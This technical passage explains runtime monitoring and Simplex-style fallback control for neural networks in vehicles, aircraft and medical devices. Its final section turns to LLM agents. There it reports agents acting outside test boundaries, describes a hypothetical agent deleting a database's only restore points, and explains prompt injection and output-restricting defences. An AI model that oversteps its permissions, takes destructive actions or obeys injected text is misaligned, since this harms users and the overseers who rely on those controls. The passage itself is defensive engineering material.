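With a camera that takes 10 images a second, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A vehicle can't brake each time, and a driver would soon ignore the warning. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 with no loss of true positives. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. Engineers should therefore recalculate published figures for the mix of inputs they expect in service.

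### Filtering over time

A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000, and the camera would produce such a run about every 13 minutes instead of a false alarm every two seconds. Waiting for the third alarm delays the response by 0.2 seconds after the first.

In practice, false alarms are correlated. If low sun makes one image look unusual, it will probably do the same to the next hundred. Filtering removes alarms caused by momentary noise, but not those caused by a harmless condition that persists. It also misses abnormal inputs that always score as normal, and discards those that last for only a frame or two.

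The right length for the filter depends on what the alarm is for. In the runway-taxiing system described earlier, He and Schumann's monitor switches to a network that works better on hazy images only after the haze has lasted 10 seconds, to prevent rapid switching back and forth. At the runway example's speed of 10 m/s, the aircraft travels 100 m in that time. A 10-second delay may be acceptable for choosing the better of two working networks, but it is far too long for avoiding an obstacle.

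The rate of alarms over a long period can be informative even when single alarms are not. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% should raise about 50 alarms in 1,000 independent normal inputs, give or take 7. If it raises 100, the conditions have almost certainly changed. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call a gradual change in the inputs *data drift* and note that engineers use it as a stand-in for accuracy because the right answers are often unavailable once a system is in use. The alarm rate can reveal that winter has arrived or that a lens is slowly getting dirty, but it does not protect the system from the first dangerous input.

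### SMIRK: a monitor in a braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety argument for a system that uses an autoencoder as its monitor. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. It works in five steps.

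1. The radar reports an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds.
2. A neural network, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, the autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A programmed check rejects physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If everything passes, the car brakes at full power.

An alarm from the autoencoder therefore stops the car from braking automatically, to prevent *ghost braking*, full braking for something other than a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could do nothing to counteract ghost braking, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

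The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. It responded to nightfall and heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a geometric shape. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. They set the threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, where the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of outliers in their validation data. The autoencoder could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at distances under 10 m, which the developers attributed to a shortage of close-up training images, so they switched it off at that range.

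A separate team tested the result on figures that the developers had not used: a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. The table shows the results within 80 m unless it gives another distance.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | – | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian | – | 210 | 2,972 |
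| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid, and without it the system would have exceeded the limit on false detections. But for every false detection it removed, it caused about nine additional missed pedestrians, all within 50 m.

About 92% of those additional misses involved the construction worker. The network on its own missed him in only 54 of about 69,000 images, but the autoencoder then rejected him in more than 2,500 others. His clothing is a plausible reason, since the training data contained three figures, all in casual or business clothes. The developers' own test, which used two other conventionally dressed adults, had not revealed the problem. In that test, the autoencoder raised misses within 80 m only from 173 to 193.

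The driving tests did not reveal it either. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, though it still hit the pedestrian in two where they had started only 15 or 20 m away. It also passed 25 randomly varied repeats. Only eight of these 50 runs involved the construction worker. If the system had a 4% chance of rejecting him in each run, it would still pass all eight about 72% of the time. A single rejection is serious because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" and ignores a rejected object for the rest of the approach.

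SMIRK met all its written requirements despite the extra misses. Those requirements set limits for pedestrians as a whole, so a monitor could meet them while rejecting one kind of person far more often than others. The figures should not be applied to real roads, since the simulated world contained only what the developers had put there.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The construction worker was unusual, but the network recognised him correctly. A network can also give a wrong answer on an input much like its training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect wrong answers, and that detecting unusual inputs is only a substitute. They call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly its *model scope*. Retraining the network changes its scope, so engineers then have to retest the monitor too.

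An experiment with brightness shows how much detecting unusual inputs can differ from detecting wrong answers. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% after an increase in brightness, and 37.9% after a much larger one. There is no brightness at which images become "unusual". A monitor that rejected every image at the smaller increase would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

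Guérin and colleagues then asked what a perfect detector of unusual inputs would achieve. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from the ordinary set and which from an unusual one. They tested it on 54 combinations of 27 unusual sets and two networks. When the unusual images showed classes of object the network had not been trained on, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on ordinary images. When the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

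The ranking of real monitors changed too. Of the six that the researchers compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of wrong answers, but it did not stand out in this way when they scored the monitors on unusual inputs. A monitor's record of normal behaviour usually includes training images that the network gets wrong, and these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. When the researchers left them out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. That share would be lower in service, because the test sets held far more unusual images than a normal day's operation would.

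*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard, by which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. Dario and colleagues likewise score their runway monitors by three effects on the complete system: the *safety gain* from using the monitor, the *residual hazard* that remains, and the *availability cost* in lost service. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. In simple counts, the safety gain is 40, the residual hazard is 10 and the availability cost is 95. An operator can judge from these figures whether the monitor is worth using, which is difficult to do from a detection rate for unusual images.

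Applying this standard requires test images on which the network fails. Dario and colleagues produce them by applying five kinds of damage, including fog, blur and noise, at three levels to 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The damage does not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the programmed rules cannot detect it, and the test measures what the other two monitors contribute.

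### Why no detector can catch everything

No useful detector can catch every possible kind of abnormal input. It must accept some inputs that were not in the training data, and some kind of abnormal input could lie entirely among those it accepts. The detector would then miss every input of that kind. Engineers can rule this out only by assuming something about how abnormal inputs differ from normal ones.

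A frozen camera, for example, keeps sending an image that was normal when the camera took it. Any monitor that judges one image at a time must treat the frozen image the same way as the original, so its true-positive rate for this fault equals its false-positive rate. A programmed check that compares each image with the previous one detects the fault almost at once. Engineers should therefore claim detection only for named faults and conditions, and test each one.

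Even the boundary of the training data is unclear. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that a new image is almost never a weighted average of training images. Ordinary test images therefore already require the network to extrapolate, and only the training examples themselves are indisputably inside the training data.

Adelard adds that engineers have to build such a monitor from training data, so it shares many of the network's assurance problems. A monitor that reads the network's own internal values may also fail on the same inputs as the network, a danger covered in a later section. In March 2026 Adelard concluded that engineers should not rely heavily on monitors to catch out-of-distribution errors, but should make the network more robust and work out what happens when an unusual input goes undetected. Sometimes they can change the surroundings instead,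 for example by installing lights so that dark images never occur.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe response to it. The taxiing aircraft can brake, but SMIRK has no harmless default, because both braking and failing to brake can kill someone. Adelard expects most systems to hand over to a person, since a conventional component can rarely do the network's job.

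The response should also match the reliability of the alarm. If only 1 alarm in 527 is genuine, the system should react mildly, such as by slowing down, leaving a larger margin or giving more weight to another sensor, and keep emergency stops for stronger evidence, such as a persistent alarm combined with disagreement between sensors. Engineers can also store the images that raised alarms and label them later, which gives them data on conditions their training set lacked.

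Another option is to switch to a different network. He and Schumann compared two networks with dirt on the camera lens. One performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor selects the less sensitive network when it detects dirt in one of those parts, and it hands control to a verified fallback when neither network is good enough. Switching can disturb the aircraft's motion, a problem He and Schumann left for future work.

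## Handing control to a simpler, verified controller

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over early enough. In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, a neural network or any other unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by. A *decision module* checks what the network is about to do and switches to the fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe.

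Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Simplex suits neural networks because its safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works. Zheng and colleagues propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, though their paper is a research agenda without experiments.

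### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A system can be within all its safety limits and already be certain to break them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. Engineers therefore need to know the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

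Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set with two conditions. Let $s$ be the current state, $\beta(s)$ the fallback's command in that state, $f(s, a)$ the state one control cycle after command $a$, and $U$ the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set $R$ is the largest set for which

$$R \cap U = \emptyset \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R.$$

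In words, $R$ contains no unsafe state, and the fallback never takes the system out of $R$. The module therefore carries out the network's proposed command $a$ when $f(s, a)$ lies in $R$, and switches to $\beta(s)$ otherwise. Either way, a system that starts in $R$ is still in $R$ after one cycle. The same is true of every later cycle, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses its command, so it remains valid after retraining. It assumes that the model $f$ is accurate, that the sensors report $s$ correctly, and that the switch works in time.

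Phan and colleagues list several ways to apply the rule. The module can simulate one cycle and check where the system ends up. If the model is uncertain, the module can calculate every state the system might reach in that cycle and require all of them to lie in $R$. Another method is to shrink $R$ by the furthest the state can move in one cycle and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. This needs less computation but takes control away from the network earlier.

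### A braking example

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ m to stop. A module that waited until the gap was 40 m would switch too late, because the car keeps moving, and the network might accelerate it, during the cycle before the fallback takes over. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car could travel 2.0 m and reach 20.2 m/s in that time. It would then need $20.2^2/(2 \times 5) \approx 40.8$ m to stop, so the module must switch while the gap is at least 42.8 m.

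1. During the cycle, the car travels $20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.01$ m.
2. Its speed rises to 20.2 m/s.
3. From that speed, the fallback needs $20.2^2/(2 \times 5) = 40.8$ m to stop.
4. The total is 42.8 m.

The module must therefore switch at a gap of 42.8 m plus the largest sensor error. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 0.5 m, the threshold is a measured gap of 43.3 m. This rule is for a module that assumes the worst command. A module that checks the actual command can leave the network in control for longer if the network is already braking.

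The result depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the same calculation gives 70 m, so a module still set to 5 m/s² would switch about 27 m too late. As in the runway example, engineers have to use the lowest deceleration they expect, unless the module has a reliable measurement of grip.

### Altering a command instead of switching

Switching controllers is abrupt. In the example, the car can go from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s² in one cycle. A filter instead leaves the network in control and changes its command only when necessary.

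A *shield* is a filter for systems with a limited number of states and commands. It enforces a rule, such as "the doors never open while the lift is moving", written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Phan and colleagues describe a version by Alshiekh and colleagues in which a program generates the shield from the rule and a model of the system.

A cart on a track divided into cells illustrates the idea. In each step the cart moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells, and this speed can change by at most one from step to step. The cart must never hit the wall at the end of the track.

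1. The program marks every state in which the cart has hit the wall.
2. It marks every other state in which all possible commands lead to a marked state. For example, if the cart has just moved 2 cells and no free cell remains ahead, it can slow only to 1 and will hit the wall.
3. It repeats this until there is nothing left to mark. A cart with a speed of 3 and two free cells can slow to 2, but that leads to the state in the previous example, so the program marks this state as well.
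4. In operation, the shield blocks any command that leads to a marked state and substitutes a permitted one. If the cart has a speed of 2 and four free cells, the shield blocks an increase to 3 but allows the cart to continue at 2.

Engineers must first divide the range of each continuous quantity, such as position or temperature, into cells. Six quantities with 100 cells each already give a trillion states.

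*Control barrier functions* avoid this by working with continuous quantities directly. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is zero or more in the states they accept and negative elsewhere. The filter then allows only commands $u$ for which the rate of change of $h$ satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha \, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses the boundary. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the network's request $u_{\text{des}}$:

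$$u_{\text{act}} = \underset{u \in \mathcal{U}}{\arg\min} \; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha \, h(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of commands the machine can physically carry out. A projection layer inside a network also finds the nearest permitted output, but this filter runs outside the network and its limits change with the state of the plant.

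For the braking car, a suitable function is the gap minus the stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, with $b = 5$ m/s². The gap shrinks at a rate of $v$ and the speed changes at a rate of $u$, so $\dot{h} = -v - vu/b$. Substituting this into the inequality and solving for $u$ gives

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table shows what happens at 20 m/s with $\alpha = 1$ per second if the network always outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

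| Gap | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter begins to intervene at 68 m, much earlier than the switch at 42.8 m, but gently. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 delays the intervention until 45.6 m and makes it sharper. The inequality is written for continuous time, but a computer holds each command for a whole cycle, so engineers need to add a margin, as they did for the switch.

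Choosing $h$ is the difficult part. If engineers used the gap minus 5 m, $\dot{h}$ would equal $-v$ whatever the command, so the filter could not influence it. Limits can also conflict. If an obstacle ahead requires braking at 3 m/s² or more, but a lorry close behind allows 2 m/s² at most, no command satisfies both inequalities. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the optimisation can become impossible to solve in operation, or that the solver may perform poorly, which makes the method unsafe. A filter therefore still needs a fallback for cycles in which it finds no answer.

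A network trained behind a filter may not learn to avoid unrecoverable commands itself. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable command with one from the fallback. When they tested the networks without this protection from 1,000 starting states, every run ended in an unrecoverable command, on average after about 15 steps. Other networks, which had received a large penalty for each unrecoverable command, completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The result was the same with two training algorithms. Engineers who train with a filter should therefore include the rejected commands in the training data, with a penalty.

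### Retraining the network while the fallback is in control

In the original Simplex architecture, a network that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the network automatically, and retrains it while the fallback runs the system. During this time the network keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. A simulator predicts the state each would have led to, and training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set.

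This approach was tested on a simulated rover, a disk 20 cm across that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the fallback controller needs 0.41 m: 0.2 m to brake, 0.2 m of clearance, and 0.01 m for obstacles that protrude between two sensors' lines of sight. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

The module switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates while the fallback was in control. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs that triggered the switching condition from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for 3 million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the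 rover had met.

Fewer takeovers also make the whole system safer, because an imperfect fallback has fewer chances to fail. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller.

The Simplex proof holds for any network, even one that keeps training in service, a case Adelard excludes. But it does not guarantee that retraining improves performance. After the first 20,000 updates, the rover ran out of time in 49 test runs, up from 35 before retraining.

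Phan and colleagues' other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. They deliberately undertrained the network. On its own, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and after retraining it never did. The fallback turns off the pump, because the system cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The recoverable set must therefore allow for the delayed effect of earlier doses. This design protects only against low blood sugar. If the pump stays off, blood sugar can rise too far, and preventing that would require another safety condition and response.

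### Doing without a verified fallback

Verifying a fallback controller is hard for complicated systems, such as a group of aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex checks the fallback's plans while the system runs, so the fallback doesn't have to be verified in advance. Each cycle has five steps.

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The unverified fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the network's command and ends in a condition that remains safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
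3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the system stays safe throughout, the module stores the sequence in place of the previous one.
4. If the sequence is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps the previous sequence.
5. The module carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

The braking rule is a simple case, in which the sequence is one cycle of the network's command followed by full braking. The method works because the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after the system carries out the first command. Engineers only need to supply one safe sequence at the start.

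In one simulation, 12 robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but all the robots arrived, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, although its developers had designed it mainly for two aircraft. The safety limit was 1,500 feet.

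| Aircraft | Closest distance with the ACAS Xu networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex allowed much straighter routes. The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is meaningful only if the simulation is exact. A real system would need a larger margin to allow for wind and sensor errors. The guarantee also depends on a decision module that can predict and direct every aircraft in the group.

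Computing time could also be an obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. If the check is too slow, the aircraft remain safe on the stored sequence, but the main controller rarely controls them. Faster code or several processors might solve this. The check is much faster for simpler systems. For seven robots with uncertain positions or movements, calculating all the states they might reach took about 2 milliseconds.

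### Tests on physical equipment

Nesti and colleagues, at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, built Simplex systems for a pendulum and a wheeled rover. In each, a single chip ran the network and the safety functions in separate compartments, so a crash or an attack in the network's compartment would not stop the safety monitor.

The pendulum stands upright on a motorised arm. No simple formula gives its recoverable set, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid inside it. The monitor calculates an index, $x^{\top} P x$, where $x$ holds the angles and speeds and the matrix $P$ describes the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. In one test, a push sent the network-controlled pendulum towards instability, and the fallback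 restored its balance.

The monitor also switches if the network's answer arrives late. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, and the limit was 4.

Nesti and colleagues left the prediction step out of the switching rule because the processor had little time to spare, so their monitor checks only the current state. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the omission caused no failure in their tests. That is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but the safety proof no longer applies. They advise other designers to include the prediction.

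The rover drove along a corridor about 20 m long. Its network set the speed and steering from three distances measured by LiDAR, a laser scanner, and the monitor used the same distances. A camera was used only to read a printed code at the end of the course. As the rover approached an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s, and the limits kept the rover safe throughout the course.

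The protection at the sides was weaker. Large safety zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 m wide, so the researchers made the side zones small. They justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack exceeded that speed. The successful run is therefore better evidence for the protection in front than for the protection at the sides. The separation also made the system harder to build, because the researchers had to divide sensors, connections and processor cores between the compartments, and they needed several attempts to get the compartments communicating well.

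*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration by the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace that resembles the runway example. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, which guides the steering. Other components estimate the same distance from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and the system continually selects the estimate with the highest confidence. It then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop.

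The slow setting gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids unnecessary stops. In the runway example, the aircraft needed 35 m to stop from 10 m/s. From 5 m/s it would need about 11 m, and its sideways drift at 5° would fall from 3.1 m to 1 m. A detector of unusual inputs helps decide when the aircraft may resume normal speed.

For the demonstration, engineers deliberately trained the network on images from only the morning or only the afternoon, then ran it at another time of day. The network steered badly, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or a success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the mechanism can work. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* presents initial results for another centre-line network, with a monitor that checks conditions over time and how probable they are.

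This approach could make updates easier. ASTM, an American standards body, has a standard, F3269-17, for limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. According to Cofer, the standard's developers want the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept changes to such a function without certifying the whole vehicle again. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for an aircraft that only needs to stay on a runway, but this is much harder when the fallback must recognise objects as well as the network does.

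### Using some of the network's information in the safety layer

A safety layer with little information about its surroundings often has to assume the worst. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier system for cars, detects obstacles with LiDAR and a programmed method that is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the method's settings. With illustrative values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$ m, it always finds an obstacle 0.6 m high within 50 m. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within 50 m.

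The method cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may brake for one it would pass safely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane. They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a network they had forced to ignore a parked obstacle.

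| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The cars with Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds to complete the route, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. With an obstacle in its own lane, neither Simplex version finished, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues sent the obstacle's position back to the planning software so it could choose a new path. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

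These are small tests without traffic. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move and no sensor fails, and its guarantee holds only while the lane estimate is correct.

### Ways the design can fail

Some systems have no safe state within reach. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that aircraft fly in separate circles until people can intervene, which works only until the fuel runs out. Turning off the pump of the artificial pancreas is also safe only for a limited time.

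Events outside the system can also move it out of the recoverable set at once. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car that needs 40 m to stop, neither the network nor the fallback can avoid a collision by braking. The switching proof does not apply, because the model $f$ did not include that event. Engineers can make the car slow down wherever someone might step out, but they have to assume where that could happen. Obstacles moving toward the car increase the distance needed. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s and both braking at 5 m/s² need 80 m between them.

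If a network fails to detect a pedestrian and the decision module relies on the network's list of objects, even a correct calculation will show that the road is clear, and the module will leave the network in control. Phan and colleagues' basic design assumes that both controllers know the full state of the system, which is seldom true of a system that relies on a camera.

Bansal and colleagues address this by barring the safety layer from using any output on which the monitored function depends, because one error could then mislead both. The safety layer may use the lane estimate because the obstacle detector does not depend on it. However, the same network produces the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so glare could spoil both. Their formulas show that if both are wrong, Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than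 the network alone. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from both designs' guarantees.

The Collins system uses several kinds of sensor, but its estimates are not fully independent either, because it resets the satellite-based position using the result of the conventional image processing. An error in that result could therefore carry over into the satellite-based estimate.

**Frequent interventions can make the network useless.** The Perception Simplex car that finished one route in ten was safe but of little use. The braking example has a similar problem in traffic. A driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front leaves a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s. A module that treats that car as a stationary obstacle needs at least 42.8 m, so it would brake constantly. If the module assumes that the car in front also needs some distance to stop, it can accept a shorter gap, but its proof then depends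 on how hard that car can brake.

Engineers should measure how often the fallback takes over in normal operation. If it takes over too often, they can use more accurate sensors, calculate a less cautious recoverable set, or add milder responses such as slowing down. Simply lowering the threshold would invalidate the proof.

**Oscillation when the network returns.** If the module returns control as soon as the network's next command is acceptable, the network may head straight for the same boundary again, and the two controllers then alternate every few cycles. Phan and colleagues point out that the return rule does not affect safety as long as the module keeps checking every command. But rapid switching can wear out equipment and make a vehicle unpleasant to ride in. It can also make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025)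 explain in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*.

The usual way to stop the oscillation is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away, as with the pendulum's thresholds of 0.1 and 1. Another is to simulate the network for several cycles and return control only if it would not trigger another switch. For a delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues use a *dwell time*, a minimum period during which the fallback stays in control. If the dwell time is too short, the oscillation may continue, and if it is too long, the network contributes little.

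The safety limit itself also needs checking. For example, the robot drives on a pavement about 2 m wide and may stray up to 1 m from its path. If the path runs down the middle and the limit applies to the robot's centre, half of the robot could be over the kerb before it breaks the limit.

### A person as the fallback

Many systems hand control to a person when the network cannot handle a situation. The same calculation applies, but with a much longer delay. As an illustration, a driver might need 5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. Engineers need to measure the actual delay for their own system, with people who are not expecting an alarm.

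A car moving at 20 m/s travels 100 m in the 5 seconds the driver takes to react and needs another 40 m to stop, so the alarm must come 140 m before the obstacle. If the network keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² while the driver reacts, the total distance rises to 215 m. If the system brakes gently at 2 m/s² as soon as the alarm sounds, the distance falls to 85 m. The system should therefore begin a safe response before the driver takes over.

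An average reaction time is not enough for this calculation. If 95% of drivers respond within 5 seconds, a system designed around that figure will still hand over too late for one driver in 20. Some people will not respond at all. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and the instructor's radio calls did not wake the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The automatic system was the fallback for a human controller. A system that relies on human takeover needs a similar last resort if harm could occur before anyone responds.

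The operator must also know what the system is doing now, which measurements are still reliable, how much time is left and which actions are still possible. This information should come from sensors and programs that do not depend on the failed network. Adelard warns that operators may have to diagnose the network's faults as they emerge, which is harder than noticing that a pump has stopped. The operator cannot tell from an alarm reading only "unusual input" whether the lens is dirty or the road ahead is closed. The controls also need to start from a suitable position, so that the takeover does not cause a sudden movement.

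People are much better suited to slow processes. An operator with half an hour before a tank overflows can check the level on a separate gauge and ask a colleague for advice. Operators can also decide whether a stopped system may start again. After a safety stop, Nesti and colleagues' rover stays still until an operator acknowledges the stop, which gives the operator time to look for the cause before the network regains control.

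## Limiting what language models can do inside a larger system

The rover could wait for an operator because standing still was safe. An email assistant has no equivalent safe state once it has sent a message, because no later command can undo the recipient's having read it.

An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or send a message. The model writes a *tool call*, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. In 2026, agents acted outside the intended boundaries of their tests. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) gives unintended actions of this kind as a reason for stronger controls.

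Several of the earlier designs rely on properties that text does not have. Engineers can clamp a pump's speed between 60% and 100%, but they can't define acceptable emails by a numerical range. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a small change in the input can change the output, but "delete the draft" and "delete the drafts" differ by one letter and should have different effects. A monitor for unusual inputs is little help when almost every email is new and a harmful one can look ordinary.

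Whether a command is harmful also depends on what it means in context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a database's disks below 80% full. The agent deletes the contents of a backup folder named "active" because it takes the name to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the database's only active restore points. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to run it.

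Text the model reads can also change what it does. A conventional computer can keep instructions and data in separate areas of memory, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. *Prompt injection* happens when a model treats text in an email or web page as an instruction, although the user never gave it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem.

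The basic idea of runtime assurance still applies, because ordinary code can stand between the model and its tools. But the code has to intervene before the tool runs, and it needs a precise rule for what to allow.

### Restricting outputs and permissions

The strictest way to limit a model is to let it choose only from a fixed list of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a customer-service model that turns each request into one such choice, for example sending a link to the customer's last order. The model never reads the result of the action, so text in the company's data cannot influence it. Engineers can review every action in advance, but the assistant cannot do anything its designers did not foresee.

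A fixed format allows more variety in the model's output. In a medical example, the model has to summarise a patient's symptoms in a form without free text. A field for fever that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot carry a hidden instruction, though the answer can still be wrong.

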